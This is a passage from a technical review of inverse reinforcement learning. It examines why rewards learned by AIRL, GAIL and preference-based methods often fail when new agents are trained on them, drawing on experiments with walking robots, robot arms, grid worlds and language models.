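In a decomposable environment, all states are linked. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either in one step, and links carry over, so if A is linked to B and B to C, then A is linked to C. The proof uses these links to show that no shaping can remain in g.

A more general theorem does not require predictable outcomes. If the learned reward depends only on the state and already produces an optimal policy in the training environment, it will also produce one under any other dynamics. Conversely, by a companion theorem, a reward that works under all dynamics must depend only on the state. Both theorems describe a reward that training has already found, so they do not show that alternating updates will find it.

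Combining the split with the formula for f against an imperfect learner gives a less favourable result. The extra term, log(p(s)/q(s)), depends only on the state, and g is the part of f that can hold any function of the state. Under the same assumptions about the environment, an optimal discriminator would therefore produce

g(s) = true reward + log(p(s) / q(s)) + constant

The reward that AIRL exports therefore still contains the learner's errors in which states it visits, but no longer its errors in which actions it takes there. This still improves on an ordinary discriminator, because g approaches the true reward as the learner approaches the expert, while the log-ratio reward goes to zero. If the learner's visit frequency for every state is within 10% of the expert's, the error in g is at most about 0.1.

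### The original transfer tests

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on small random environments with 16 states and four actions, where the true reward was 1 in one state and zero in the others. With a state-only reward, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant. When they then replaced the environment's dynamics and trained a new policy on the frozen reward, the policy performed optimally. A policy trained on a reward that also depended on actions did only slightly better than random choice.

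The two harder tests used simulated motion. In one, a point had to get around a wall in a maze to reach a goal, and the wall blocked the opposite side in the test environment. In the other, a simulated ant learned to run forwards, and the experimenters then shrank and disabled two of its front legs. The scores below are averages over five runs, and higher is better.

| | Maze with moved wall | Disabled ant |
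|---|---|---|
| Trajectory discriminator, reward on state and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| Trajectory discriminator, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAIL's policy, moved without retraining | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | reached the goal consistently | 130.3 |
| Training on the true reward | – | 315.5 |

In the maze, new agents trained on rewards that depended on actions took the old path, which was now blocked. With the state-only reward, the disabled ant reached 41% of the score it achieved with the true reward, while the alternatives produced no forward movement. Fu and colleagues report that the ant learned to turn round and crawl backwards, a new gait that a copy of the original policy could not have produced.

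These results are the main evidence that AIRL's rewards can be reused, since each score comes from a new policy trained on a frozen reward. AIRL's lead over trajectory discriminators is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the trajectory discriminators also failed in the original environment. It is fairer to compare AIRL rewards that depend on actions with ones that don't, and that comparison supports the split between reward and shaping.

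The tests do not isolate the effect of giving the discriminator the learner's probabilities. None of them retrained on an ordinary discriminator's reward, because they used only the policy from GAIL. In the motion tasks, g was also linear, so it could represent fewer spurious patterns than a larger network. On HalfCheetah in the unchanged environment, the state-only restriction cut AIRL's imitation score from 1,840 to 892.

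### Why independence at the optimum may not hold in training

The claim of independence assumes that the discriminator has finished learning, as do convergence arguments for adversarial imitation. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) states that the learner's visitation distribution converges to the expert's if the discriminator reaches its optimum at every iteration. In practice, the discriminator takes a few gradient steps before the learner's next update.

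In a density-aware discriminator the target at least stays in place during those steps, but the learner determines how quickly each part of the reward approaches it. For one crossing in the river example, the slope of the training objective with respect to f is

q (p − exp(f)) / (exp(f) + q)

This is zero when exp(f) = p, the correct value, but also when q = 0, whatever the value of f. If the learner never takes the bridge, the discriminator can tell from q alone that every bridge trip is the expert's, so training does not correct f. When q is small, training corrects f slowly. If f starts at log(1/3) for every crossing, the bridge's reward improves about 13 times more slowly against a learner that takes the bridge on 1% of trips than against one that takes it on 20%. A reward saved partway through training will therefore be most accurate where recent learners have been.

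The learned reward can also depend on the learner through finite samples, because the formula uses the learner's exact probabilities while the training data contain only the trips it happened to take. The late learner takes the ferry on 5% of trips, but a batch of 100 could easily contain two ferry trips instead of five. A discriminator trained to its optimum on that batch would give the ferry a value of −1.39 instead of −2.30, above the tunnel's. Small steps over many batches would average out much of this noise, so more discriminator training on each batch is not always better.

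The largest errors are likely where neither the expert nor the learner goes. Suppose the river also has a ford that neither of them uses, and the network happens to output zero for it. The other three crossings have negative rewards, because those rewards are logarithms of probabilities below 1, so the ford has the highest reward. A new agent with the standard entropy bonus would take it on half its trips. An exact calculation of Z would include the ford and prevent this, but a sampled estimate leaves it out because nobody samples it. In a full inner loop, the learner would discover the ford, and the next update would lower its reward. A learner that takes small steps from near the expert's behaviour may never try it.

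Guided cost learning gave an early sign of this problem on a real robot. Finn and colleagues trained a two-armed PR2 to place a dish in a rack and to pour almonds into a cup, using 25 to 30 human demonstrations of each task. They then compared the policy trained alongside the cost with a new policy trained on the finished cost, testing both on target positions outside the demonstrations. Both policies placed the dish successfully every time. In the pouring task, the jointly trained policy had a success rate of 84.7%, while the new one had only 34%.

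Finn and colleagues attributed the difference to a cost that was "local in nature due to the choice of sampling distribution", and recommended keeping the policy and discarding the cost when this happens. Their method computed importance weights from the policy's known probabilities, so using those probabilities was not enough to prevent the failure. But the cup had also moved. The cost trained jointly with the policy could still be updated at the new position, while the finished cost could not, so the gap may partly reflect ordinary overfitting to the demonstrated positions.

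Fu and colleagues met a similar problem with AIRL. They write that IRL rewards commonly explain behaviour only near the current policy, because a reward can lose the signal it gave to earlier policies. This makes the final reward hard to optimise from scratch. They partly countered the problem by also training the discriminator on behaviour from the last 20 iterations. The original transfer results therefore come from a discriminator that had both the learner's probabilities and stored data, and do not show what the probabilities would have achieved alone.

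### A dispute over AIRL's transfer failures

Several later studies reported poor transfer from AIRL's rewards, and some researchers blamed unrealistic assumptions in its theory, especially decomposability. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) argues instead that the theory's requirements almost always hold in large environments and that the reinforcement learning algorithm used to train the learner causes the poor transfer.

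They replace decomposability with a condition on the matrix P, whose entries give the probability of moving from each state to each other state under the optimal policy. With |S| states and I the identity matrix, they require

rank(P − I) = |S| − 1

In effect, the agent must end up in the same set of states wherever it starts. A city with two destinations that cars never leave would fail this condition.

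Since P is usually unknown, Zhang and colleagues treat it as random. They draw each row from a flat Dirichlet distribution, which makes every set of transition probabilities equally likely. Random matrix theory shows that, as the number of states grows, one singular value of P − I stays at zero while the others approach 1, so the rank condition holds with high probability. Their simulations with 900 and 2,500 states are consistent with this.

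Most environments don't satisfy the assumption about P. It lets the agent jump from any state to almost any other, whereas a car at one of 1,000 junctions with four roads out can reach at most four others next. Zhang and colleagues extend the proof to a limited number of obstacles, but in their maze simulations the singular values moved further from 1 as the barriers grew wider.

A more serious problem is that the rank condition does not guarantee a transferable reward. Suppose there are two junctions, A and B, with one road from A to B and one back. The rank of P − I is 1, so the condition holds. The true reward is 0 at A and 0.5 at B, and the learned reward is 1 at A and −0.5 at B. The driver has no choice of route, and a lap earns 0.5 under either reward if we ignore discounting, so both rewards fit the expert. If the city later allows cars to wait at a junction, the true reward favours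 waiting at B, but the learned reward favours waiting at A. The proof does not cover this case because it sets the difference between the two rewards to zero before solving for the shaping term. Fu and colleagues' decomposability condition correctly excludes the loop, since A and B never share a predecessor.

In experiments separate from this argument, Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of training the learner inside AIRL: proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses only data from the current policy, and soft actor-critic (SAC), which also reuses older data. They then trained new policies on the resulting rewards in two altered mazes and on two altered ants, with five random seeds each. The rewards learned with PPO transferred well, and SAC trained on them performed nearly as well as SAC trained on the true reward. The rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly.

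Their explanation is that reusing old data requires a correction by the ratio of new to old action probabilities, which adds variance to training. However, *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by an overlapping group, gives an update equation for SAC that contains no such ratio. Zhang and colleagues instead blamed SAC's entropy bonus. If the expert optimises reward alone while the learner also optimises entropy, the learned reward has to compensate for the difference, and they derive an extra term in it that contains the logarithm of the imitated policy.

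If the learned reward depended only on the expert, replacing PPO with SAC during imitation should not have changed it. Whichever explanation is right, the large difference in transfer suggests that the reward in these experiments still depended on how the learner was trained.

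## What happens when a new agent is trained on the final reward?

The original AIRL experiments didn't include training a new agent on an ordinary discriminator's reward. Sapora and colleagues ran this test in 2024, in the environment where the expert gave its demonstrations, so changed dynamics can't explain the failures they found.

### Walking robots

The test used four simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker, the four-legged Ant and a Humanoid. The experts were PPO agents trained for 50 million steps on the true reward, and the imitation algorithm received 100 expert trajectories. The baseline was GAIL with later refinements, such as a penalty on steep slopes in the discriminator and learning rates that fell during training. Its discriminator received states, but not actions or the learner's probabilities. By the log-ratio argument, its reward should therefore depend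 on how often the current learner reaches each state.

On Ant, new agents trained on the final reward ended with a negative true return, thousands of points below what Sapora and colleagues' repaired method achieved. On the other three robots, the new agents improved for a while and then levelled off below the expert. These results are averages over five random seeds. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the agents were stuck and might never have reached the expert's level. If the reward had only been slow to learn from, their returns should have kept rising. But a plateau does not prove that the reward favours the wrong behaviour, because an agent can also get stuck while optimising a correct reward.

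Sapora and colleagues also measured how closely the final reward tracked the true one. The correlation was −0.02 (standard error 0.09) with a single learner, and 0.14 for the average of five rewards, each from a separate learner and discriminator. The measurements used states that the learner visited, where the discriminator had plenty of data, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the low correlations. They do follow from the log-ratio argument, because once the learner has nearly matched the expert, the reward mostly reflects the learner's small remaining errors.

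A low correlation alone would be weak evidence of a bad reward, since a large shaping term could also cause it. The retraining results are more direct evidence because they show how agents behave when they optimise the reward.

Sapora and colleagues attribute the failure to modern methods taking only a small policy step on each reward, where a classical algorithm would train the policy fully. With their settings, the reward changed 2,441 times in a run. Between changes, the learner collected about 20,000 steps of experience and made one round of updates. A new agent may need millions of steps on the last reward alone.

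Running a full inner loop of 50 million steps after each of the 2,441 changes would take about 122 billion steps. A classical algorithm would probably need far fewer changes, but even 20 would take a billion steps.

This explanation accounts for the missing guarantee better than for the failure itself. Without a full inner loop, a bad reward can go unnoticed, but something else has to make the reward bad in the first place. The learner's influence on the log-ratio would do that. Sapora and colleagues did not run a full inner loop on the same robots for comparison. They rely on earlier work in robotics and computer vision for the claim that classical rewards retrain well, and those studies differ from theirs in much more than the length of the inner loop. (They also propose several fixes, which include keeping old learners' behaviour and occasionally restarting the learner.)

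### A robot arm with a target speed

Glazer and colleagues reported a similar failure in 2024 with a different algorithm. They were interested in household robots. It may be easy to write a reward for mopping the floor but hard to write one that covers everything the robot should do along the way, such as handling delicate objects with care and closing cupboard doors. They therefore split the reward into a known task reward and an unknown "common-sense" reward, and used IRL to learn only the second.

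Their discriminator is AIRL's with the task reward added:

D = exp(f + task reward) / (exp(f + task reward) + π(a|s))

Here f is the learned common-sense reward.

They tested the method on Meta-world, a collection of tasks for a simulated robot arm, with two very simple common-sense rewards. One of them was highest when the end of the arm moved at a target speed of about 0.8:

common-sense reward = −C × |speed − target|

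The other had the same form but set a target of about 3 for the size of the action, measured as the sum of the absolute values of its components. Neither reward depended on the task, and the one based on action size didn't depend on the state either. A neural network should be able to represent both easily.

In Glazer and colleagues' main single-task experiment, the arm had to reach a point past a wall. They gave the algorithm 60,000 expert trajectories, 600 times as many as Sapora and colleagues used, and ran each experiment with five random initialisations. The learner acquired the desired speed or action size during IRL, but a new agent trained on the final reward did not, even with the same task and target position. Two other tasks, closing a drawer and pressing a button, gave similar results. For speed, the correlation between the learned and true common-sense rewards was only 0.18.

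All of these agents succeeded at the task itself every time because the task reward was known. They could therefore learn in this environment, and the failure lay in the part of the reward learned by IRL.

AIRL's formula makes this result more surprising. If the learner had matched the expert and the discriminator were optimal, f plus the task reward would equal the logarithm of the expert's action probability. A new agent trained with the standard entropy bonus would then reproduce the expert on that task, even if f encoded the expert's whole policy and contained nothing general about speed. The failure on the same task therefore suggests that the learner had not fully matched the expert, the discriminator was not optimal, or the two training runs differed in some other way.

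There was one such difference, in the weight given to f. During IRL, Glazer and colleagues multiplied f by the current task reward divided by its maximum, so f had little influence until the learner was doing well at the task. The new agent received f at full weight from the start, so its total reward differed from the learner's, particularly in states where the task was going badly. Retraining with the original weighting would have shown how much this mattered. The change in weighting was not enough to cause failure by itself, because the more successful experiments below included the same change.

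The reinforcement learning algorithm could also have contributed. Glazer and colleagues used SAC, which Zhang and colleagues blamed for poor transfer from AIRL. But SAC can't explain the failures on the walking robots, because Sapora and colleagues used PPO there.

### Training across targets and tasks

To remedy this, Glazer and colleagues learned one common-sense reward from several experts at once. Each expert had its own learner, but all the discriminators shared the same f.

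They began with five versions of one task that differed only in the target, such as the position of the drawer. The algorithm received 10,000 trajectories from each of the five experts, 50,000 in total, slightly fewer than in the single-target experiment. They then trained new agents on unseen targets and on other tasks. The table shows the speed these agents reached, as a percentage of the target speed. Each row is the task used to learn the reward, and each column is the new agent's task.

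| | Reach past wall | Press button | Close drawer | Push back | Coffee button |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach past wall | **93%** | 40% | 43% | 40% | 25% |
| Press button | 36% | **82%** | 50% | 31% | 21% |
| Close drawer | 34% | 48% | **89%** | 35% | 24% |
| Push back | 25% | 25% | 20% | **88%** | 22% |
| Coffee button | 28% | 32% | 35% | 38% | **91%** |

On the diagonal, where the new agents had the same task as the experts but new targets, they came fairly close to the desired speed. So a reward learned from five targets worked on a sixth, even though a reward learned from one target had failed on the very target it was learned from. Having more demonstrations can't explain the improvement, because the total number went down.

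On tasks other than the original, the agents reached between 20% and 50% of the target speed. This may be no better than using no learned reward, because in a later experiment on another task, an agent trained on the task reward alone moved at 0.32, or 40% of the target. Action size shows the same pattern. Agents reached 90% to 92% of the target on the original task and 43% to 63% on others, while the agent without a learned reward reached about 52%.

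The formula suggests why these rewards were tied to one task. With a single kind of task, f can encode much of how the expert does it, such as how the arm approaches a drawer. The reward then works for a drawer in a new position but not for a coffee machine.

In the final experiment, Glazer and colleagues used six tasks with five targets each and trained new agents on a task that had not been used to train the reward.

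| | Speed | Success with speed reward | Action size | Success with action-size reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, with true common-sense reward | 0.81 | 100% | 2.95 | 100% |
| Task reward alone | 0.32 | 100% | 1.57 | 100% |
| Task reward plus learned f | 0.69 | 98.9% | 2.75 | 99.9% |
| AIRL learning the whole reward | 0.11 | 67.5% | 1.30 | 63.5% |

The learned reward closed about three-quarters of the speed gap between the expert and the agent with only a task reward, and about 85% of the gap in action size. On the unseen task, its correlation with the true common-sense reward was 0.88 for speed and 0.81 for action size.

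The last row shows how much the known task reward helped. Without that reward, a multi-task version of AIRL had to learn the task and the common-sense behaviour together. It did worse on both, even though it also received demonstrations of the test task.

Glazer and colleagues think that training on many tasks keeps spurious patterns specific to one task out of the reward. Another possible explanation is that thirty learners with different remaining errors share one f, so f can't fit any one learner's errors as closely. Their experiments changed the experts and the learners together, so the results don't distinguish between these explanations.

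A cleaner test would use a single task and target, and train several learners from different random seeds against one shared f. The closest result comes from Sapora and colleagues, who compared one learner with five and found that the correlation rose only from −0.02 to 0.14. But each of their learners had its own discriminator and the final reward was an average, so no single network had to fit all five.

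### Rewards learned from preferences

McKinney and colleagues had run a similar retraining test in 2023 on rewards learned from preferences. In this method, a policy produces short segments of behaviour, and a person or a program says which of two segments is better. The reward is fitted to a standard model of such choices:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

R(A) is the sum of the rewards in segment A. The policy then trains on the updated reward and produces new segments, and the cycle repeats. McKinney and colleagues generated the preferences by applying the formula to the true reward, which also let them score the policies exactly. They credit the basic design to a half-page 2018 experiment on Atari games.

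Their main experiment used HalfCheetah. Each run had 50 rounds and 2,000 comparisons in total, but the original policy trained for anywhere from one million to eight million steps. The policy therefore trained for between 20,000 and 160,000 steps in each round before it supplied new segments. For each amount of training, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each, making 50 retraining runs.

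With more training, the original policy improved, but new agents trained on the final reward performed worse. So the method that scored best on the usual measure, the performance of the policy trained alongside the reward, produced the least reusable rewards.

In an example from McKinney and colleagues, nearly all the segments compared in a run with eight million training steps came from good behaviour, while those in a run with one million steps covered the range from bad to good much more evenly. They suggest that the reward from the longer run overfits to good behaviour, and so gives poor guidance to a new agent, which starts by acting randomly.

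A second experiment distinguishes a misleading reward from one that is just hard to learn from. The environment was a 20-by-20 grid divided into an inside and an outside room, with a narrow gap between them. The agent earned reward for staying inside. Because the grid was small, McKinney and colleagues could calculate the new agent's policy directly from the frozen reward, without trial-and-error learning that might get stuck. With a single reward network, some new agents did much better than the original policy, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing.

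The original policies rarely went outside, so the reward network had little data on outside cells and sometimes gave them a very high reward by accident. A new agent would then go to those cells. The ford in the river example is the same kind of error. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward networks instead of using one, the accidental peaks became smaller, and every new agent did at least as well as the original policy.

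These results apply only partly to adversarial IRL. In preference learning, the correct reward doesn't depend on the policy. If the comparisons covered all behaviour, the true reward would predict them best, whichever policy produced the segments. The policy affects only which behaviour the comparisons cover. In GAIL, the policy also affects the value that the best discriminator assigns to a state, even with unlimited data. The failures McKinney and colleagues report therefore show that retraining can go wrong even when the correct reward doesn't depend on the policy. A failed retraining test in IRL is thus consistent with learner dependence but can't establish it.

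McKinney and colleagues' results also suggest that small policy steps are not the whole problem. If they were, more policy training between reward updates should have helped, but on HalfCheetah it did harm. Each round continued training the policy from the previous round, so extra training moved it further from a beginner's behaviour. A classical inner loop that starts from scratch would pass through that behaviour every time. A full inner loop may therefore help partly because it starts afresh, although the researchers did not test this.

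Longer training did not cause this harm in a simpler grid of 10 by 10 cells. After 400,000 steps the learned reward had drifted away from the true one, by a measure that ignores shaping and scale, but new agents still did well. McKinney and colleagues suggest that in such a small environment the original policy may become optimal for the current reward in every round. This would be close to running a full inner loop, and it would leave no gap between the original policy and a new agent.

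They caution that their environments and true rewards were simple, and that remedies that work at this scale may not work at a larger one. A reward can also pass the retraining test and later fail. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) trained new agents for far longer than the training length used to repair the reward, and performance deteriorated in glucose monitoring but improved in pandemic simulations.

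### Where new agents succeeded

Retraining sometimes works, even with adversarial methods. In *BC-IRL* (2023), new policies trained on AIRL's frozen reward reached the goal 96% of the time in the setting where AIRL had learned the reward. AIRL had trouble only when the starting positions or goals changed more substantially. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) also retrained in the original environment, using the reward from an ensemble of discriminators, and the new agents reached the expert's level on every robot except Hopper.

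An earlier paper, *f-IRL*, trained new SAC agents to convergence on the rewards from several IRL methods. According to McKinney and colleagues, agents trained on f-IRL's own reward matched the expert. The comparison with AIRL was incomplete because it left out AIRL's rewards on tasks where AIRL had imitated poorly. The gap between imitation and reward learning is clearest when the learner imitates well but a new agent trained on its reward does not, as in Glazer and colleagues' experiments.

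*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025), which has the same first author as *EvIL*, reports scores for GAIL and AIRL as baselines but does not repeat the test of training new agents on the final rewards from these methods. Its own method replaces the reward network with Python code. A language model writes many candidate reward functions, keeps those that best separate the expert's states from others, and revises them where they fail.

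In BabyAI, a set of small maze tasks, the algorithm compared the expert only with random behaviour, so no learner influenced the reward while it was being written. PPO agents trained on the finished reward code did at least as well as agents trained on the true reward in eight of the nine individual tasks in the main results. In the ninth, where the agent had to open a matching door, they succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% for agents trained on the true reward.

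This shows that a reward can be useful to a new agent without an adversarial loop, but it doesn't isolate the effect of removing the learner, because other things changed too. A short program can represent fewer accidental patterns than a neural network, and the language model's training gives it information about what a sensible maze task might be.

### Language models

*Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar et al., 2024) found that fine-tuning language models on a reward learned by IRL worked about as well as fine-tuning them on the original reward. The expert was a language model already trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce text that a reward model scores highly. Here the reward model was a classifier that penalised toxic text. The aim was to recover that reward from the tuned model's outputs and use the recovered version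 for another round of RLHF.

The experiments used two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. For the same prompt, the IRL method took a non-toxic output from the model after RLHF and a toxic one from the model before it, then trained a reward to score the first higher by a margin, without an adversarial loop. Training updated only a linear layer on top of the reward network. The resulting rewards classified text as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger.

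The table gives the probability of toxic output on RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of prompts, averaged over 15 random seeds. The starting model had received only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

| | 70M model | 410M model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| RLHF with the original reward | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| RLHF with the IRL reward | 6.2% | 22.3% |
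| RLHF with an IRL reward from a poorly tuned expert | 16.5% | 23.6% |

The IRL reward and the original reward each reduced the smaller model's toxicity by about half. The larger model is a weaker test, because even the original reward lowered its toxicity by only 1.5 percentage points. The result also depends on the expert. In the last row, the original RLHF had gone badly, and the reward that IRL extracted from it made the smaller model more toxic than it had been at the start.

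This was an easier problem than those in the robot studies. The training pairs consisted of toxic and non-toxic text, so they already reflected what the true reward measured. An algorithm trained only on an expert's walking gets no examples sorted by true reward.

The new training run also resembled the conditions under which a learner-dependent reward should still work. In the river example, a new agent trained on a frozen log-ratio reward learned the wrong behavior, but the original learner matched the expert's distribution exactly if it started from its old policy and was trained with a KL penalty for moving away from it. Joselowitz and colleagues learned their reward by contrasting the expert with the model before RLHF, and their RLHF procedure included a KL penalty against large changes. Their comparison with ordinary RLHF suggests that the new run started from that model. The exact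 calculation doesn't apply to a reward trained with a margin, but a reward that describes the difference between the expert and the starting model may be enough for such a run.

*IR3* (2026) reports a more detailed test, also on language models. It points out that a reconstructed reward can match the true one on average and still differ where it matters most for training. To check for this, *IR3* trains new policies from the original starting model on the reconstructed reward. These policies recovered 96% to 99% of the improvement the experts achieved under the true reward.

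For one of the reward models, GPT-4 compared the new policy's answers with the expert's and preferred the new policy's 48.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. The two policies also scored within half a percentage point of each other on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. These results are much better than those Sapora and colleagues got on walking robots, but the new policy again began from a capable model, whereas the robots' new agents began with random behaviour. Training a model from a different family on the same reward would be a harder test of whether the reward is useful without that starting point.

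## Is the moving reward the cause, or do other faults explain the failures?

A failed retraining test shows that a reward is unusable, but several faults could be the cause. The reward may have changed as the learner changed, as the log-ratio argument predicts. It may have overfitted to the demonstrations, or it may have arbitrary values in states that neither the expert nor the learner visited. The reward may also be correct, but the new agent failed to optimise it because of poor shaping, a weak reinforcement learning algorithm or an unlucky random seed.

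A new agent trained on a frozen reward can fail because the reward is bad or because the agent's search failed. The true return can't distinguish these cases, but the experimenter can by adding up the frozen reward along the expert's recorded trajectories and comparing the total with what the new agent earns. If the new agent trains with an entropy bonus, the comparison has to include it. If the new agent earns less than the expert, a better policy exists under that reward and the agent didn't find it. If it earns more while behaving worse, the reward favours the wrong behaviour.

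### Correct rewards that are slow to learn from

Because the game behind adversarial IRL doesn't favour well-shaped rewards, Sapora and colleagues treat shaping as a separate problem. Their method, EvIL, first learns a reward and freezes it, then searches for a function Φ whose shaping term makes that reward easier to learn from. The search uses evolution strategies, which improve a network by trying random variations of it:

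```
repeat:
    make 64 randomly altered copies of Φ
    for each copy:
        train a new policy from scratch on the
            frozen reward plus the shaping term
        score ← area under the policy's learning curve
    move Φ towards the copies with the highest scores
```

A copy scores well if its policy starts earning reward early. The shaping term resets the potential to its starting value at the last step of each episode, so shaping doesn't change any policy's return.

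The search takes a lot of compute because 300 generations require 19,200 training runs, although Sapora and colleagues shortened these runs, using only the first 20% of normal training on Hopper and Walker. They recommend the search mainly when a simulator that needs little compute is available.

The evolved term clearly improved retraining on all four walking robots, and on Hopper and Humanoid the new agents matched or exceeded the expert. Since shaping can't change the optimal policy, the unshaped reward must already have allowed better behaviour than the earlier agents had found. Using the expert's estimate of each state's value as Φ, a more obvious choice, helped on Ant but hindered training on the other three. Sapora and colleagues suspect that this estimate is accurate only in states the expert visits, while a new agent starts out in quite different ones.

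However, they evolved the shaping term for a reward they had already improved in other ways. The result shows that poor shaping remained after those repairs, but it doesn't show that poor shaping caused the original failures. A better test would evolve a term for the unrepaired reward. If that reward favoured the right behaviour but was slow to learn from, new agents trained with the term should reach the expert's level. If it favoured the wrong behaviour, the term would only help agents learn that behaviour sooner, because the search scores policies by the learned reward.

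Sapora and colleagues also tested whether the reward network was too small to describe the expert. Widening its two hidden layers to 512 units didn't raise the learned reward's correlation with the true reward, and in the repaired version with five learners the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.51. This suggests overfitting more than a lack of capacity.

### Overfitting to the demonstrations

*BC-IRL* attributes the failures to the maximum entropy objective, which raises the reward along the demonstrated paths and lowers it elsewhere. In its illustrative task, a point has five steps to reach the centre of a plane, and the four demonstrations start from the four corners. AIRL learned an X-shaped reward that was high along these paths and uniformly low elsewhere. An agent that starts between the arms of the X therefore gets almost no indication of which way to go.

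The paper's own method evaluates a reward by its effect on a policy. It takes one reinforcement learning step on the current reward and measures how far the updated policy's actions are from the expert's on the demonstrations. It then adjusts the reward so that the same step would have brought them closer. In the illustrative task, this produced a reward shaped like a smooth bowl centred on the goal.

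The table shows the squared distance from the goal at the end of an episode, averaged over three seeds, so lower is better. The new starting positions did not overlap with the original ones.

| | Learner | New agent, original starts | New agent, new starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| f-IRL | 0.07 | 0.08 | 1.04 |
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 | 2.07 | 1.60 |
| Exact maximum entropy IRL | – | 0.30 | 0.36 |
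| Method from *BC-IRL* | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Most of AIRL's 0.53, which looks like overfitting, may come from a single run. The paper labels its spread of 0.78 a standard error across three runs, but it is too large to be one. If it is a standard deviation, one run must have ended at about 1.43, while the other two averaged about 0.08, the same as the learner. With three times as much training, the new agents reached 0.08 with a spread of 0.01. The reward therefore had its peak in nearly the right place, and the agents needed more time or better luck. *BC-IRL* likewise attributes the delay to poor shaping.

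Guided cost learning failed more severely. Its new agents ended far from the goal even when they started from the original positions, and the spread was only 0.09, so the failure was probably not due to an unlucky seed. Exact maximum entropy IRL has the same objective but calculates Z on a grid, without a learner, and its new agents ended much closer to the goal. This suggests that the problem came from estimating Z with the learner's samples, although the two methods also used different training settings. Guided cost learning corrects for the learner's probabilities, so its target should not move with the learner. Bad values in states that the learner rarely sampled are therefore a more likely cause than a moving reward.

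The exact method had no learner for the reward to depend on, but its results averaged 0.30 with a spread of 0.40, so at least one of its runs also went badly.

A larger test of overfitting used a simulated robot arm. The arm had to reach goals inside a cube with 0.2-metre sides, and the experimenters then trained new agents on goals from larger cubes. At 0.55 metres, agents trained on AIRL's reward succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 76% for the paper's method. More demonstrations didn't help AIRL there. In a separate set of results, its success rate was 42% with five demonstrations and 38% with 100. All the demonstrations came from the small cube, so their location seems to have mattered more than their number.

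These results don't show whether AIRL's reward failed because of overfitting or because it moved, since the new method changes both. The gradient of the new method's objective with respect to the reward contains the factor π(s) − a, the gap between the policy's action and the expert's. Once the learner matches the demonstrations, this gap is zero and the reward stops changing, whereas an ordinary discriminator would keep moving towards a constant.

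The new method also had trouble when an obstacle blocked the point's path. Its learner ended at 0.08, but new agents trained from the original starting positions ended at 0.62. The learner had trained for 15 million steps and the new agents for 5 million, so the new agents' shorter training may account for some of the gap.

### States that nobody visited

Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) point out in *Noise-Conditioned Energy-Based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* that a discriminator's output is often arbitrary in states that neither the expert nor the learner visits. The same kind of error appeared at the ford in the river example and in the outside cells in McKinney and colleagues' grid.

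The states where a failed agent ends up can help identify the cause. If it settles in states that appear in neither the expert's nor the learner's training data, arbitrary reward values are the likely cause. If it stays among familiar states but visits them in the wrong proportions, like a driver who always takes the ferry, the log-ratio argument is a better explanation. Arbitrary values can't fully explain the results on the walking robots, because the low correlations there came from states the learner did visit.

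Sapora and colleagues describe a related problem, in which the learner settles early and the discriminator overfits to the narrow range of states the learner visits. They occasionally restarted the learner from random weights, which raised the correlation from −0.02 to 0.29 (standard error 0.16). The improvement could come from the new states a restarted learner visits, from the change in the frequencies that the discriminator compares with the expert's, or both.

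### What demonstrations leave open

*How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) describes a limit that even an IRL algorithm without any of these faults would face. If the expert is optimal, its demonstrations show which policy is best under the true reward, but not how well any other policy would do.

Suppose the expert always takes the bridge. One reward gives the bridge 1, the tunnel 0.9 and the ferry 0, while another gives the bridge 1, the tunnel 0 and the ferry 0.9. Both fit every demonstration. If the bridge closes, a new driver following the first reward takes the tunnel, and one following the second takes the ferry. An expert who sometimes used the tunnel and the ferry would provide some evidence about which reward is right, but only if we assume, as maximum entropy IRL does, that the expert chooses lower-reward routes less often.

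This limit mainly affects transfer. In an unchanged city, either reward would lead a perfect optimiser to the bridge, so the ambiguity alone doesn't explain failures in the original environment. The ambiguity can still contribute to them if the new agent never finds the best policy, because the policy it settles on depends on reward values that the demonstrations didn't determine.

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, measure how badly a reward r fits an expert by the difference

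J*(r) − J(expert, r)

where J*(r) is the best return any policy can achieve under r. A difference of zero means that the expert is optimal. If a new agent earns more than the expert under the frozen reward, as in the check above, the difference is at least that large.

Nobody can reliably estimate this difference from recorded behaviour alone if the recordings leave out part of the environment. The proof uses a two-step example in which the expert always turns left at a junction, into a street with a reward of 0, and nobody in the recordings turns right. If the right turn leads to the same street, the expert is optimal and the difference is 0. If it leads to a street with a reward of 1, the difference is 1. The recordings would look the same in both cases, even if there were infinitely many of them.

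Someone who wants to reuse a reward therefore has to find out what happens after actions the expert never takes, for instance by training a new agent with it. A small difference isn't enough to make a reward useful, since even a reward that is zero everywhere produces one.

### Does the reward actually move?

Some researchers take it as settled that the moving reward causes the failures. *BC-IRL* left GAIL out of its reward comparison because GAIL's reward is coupled to the current policy and "therefore cannot train policies from scratch", but the paper did not test that claim.

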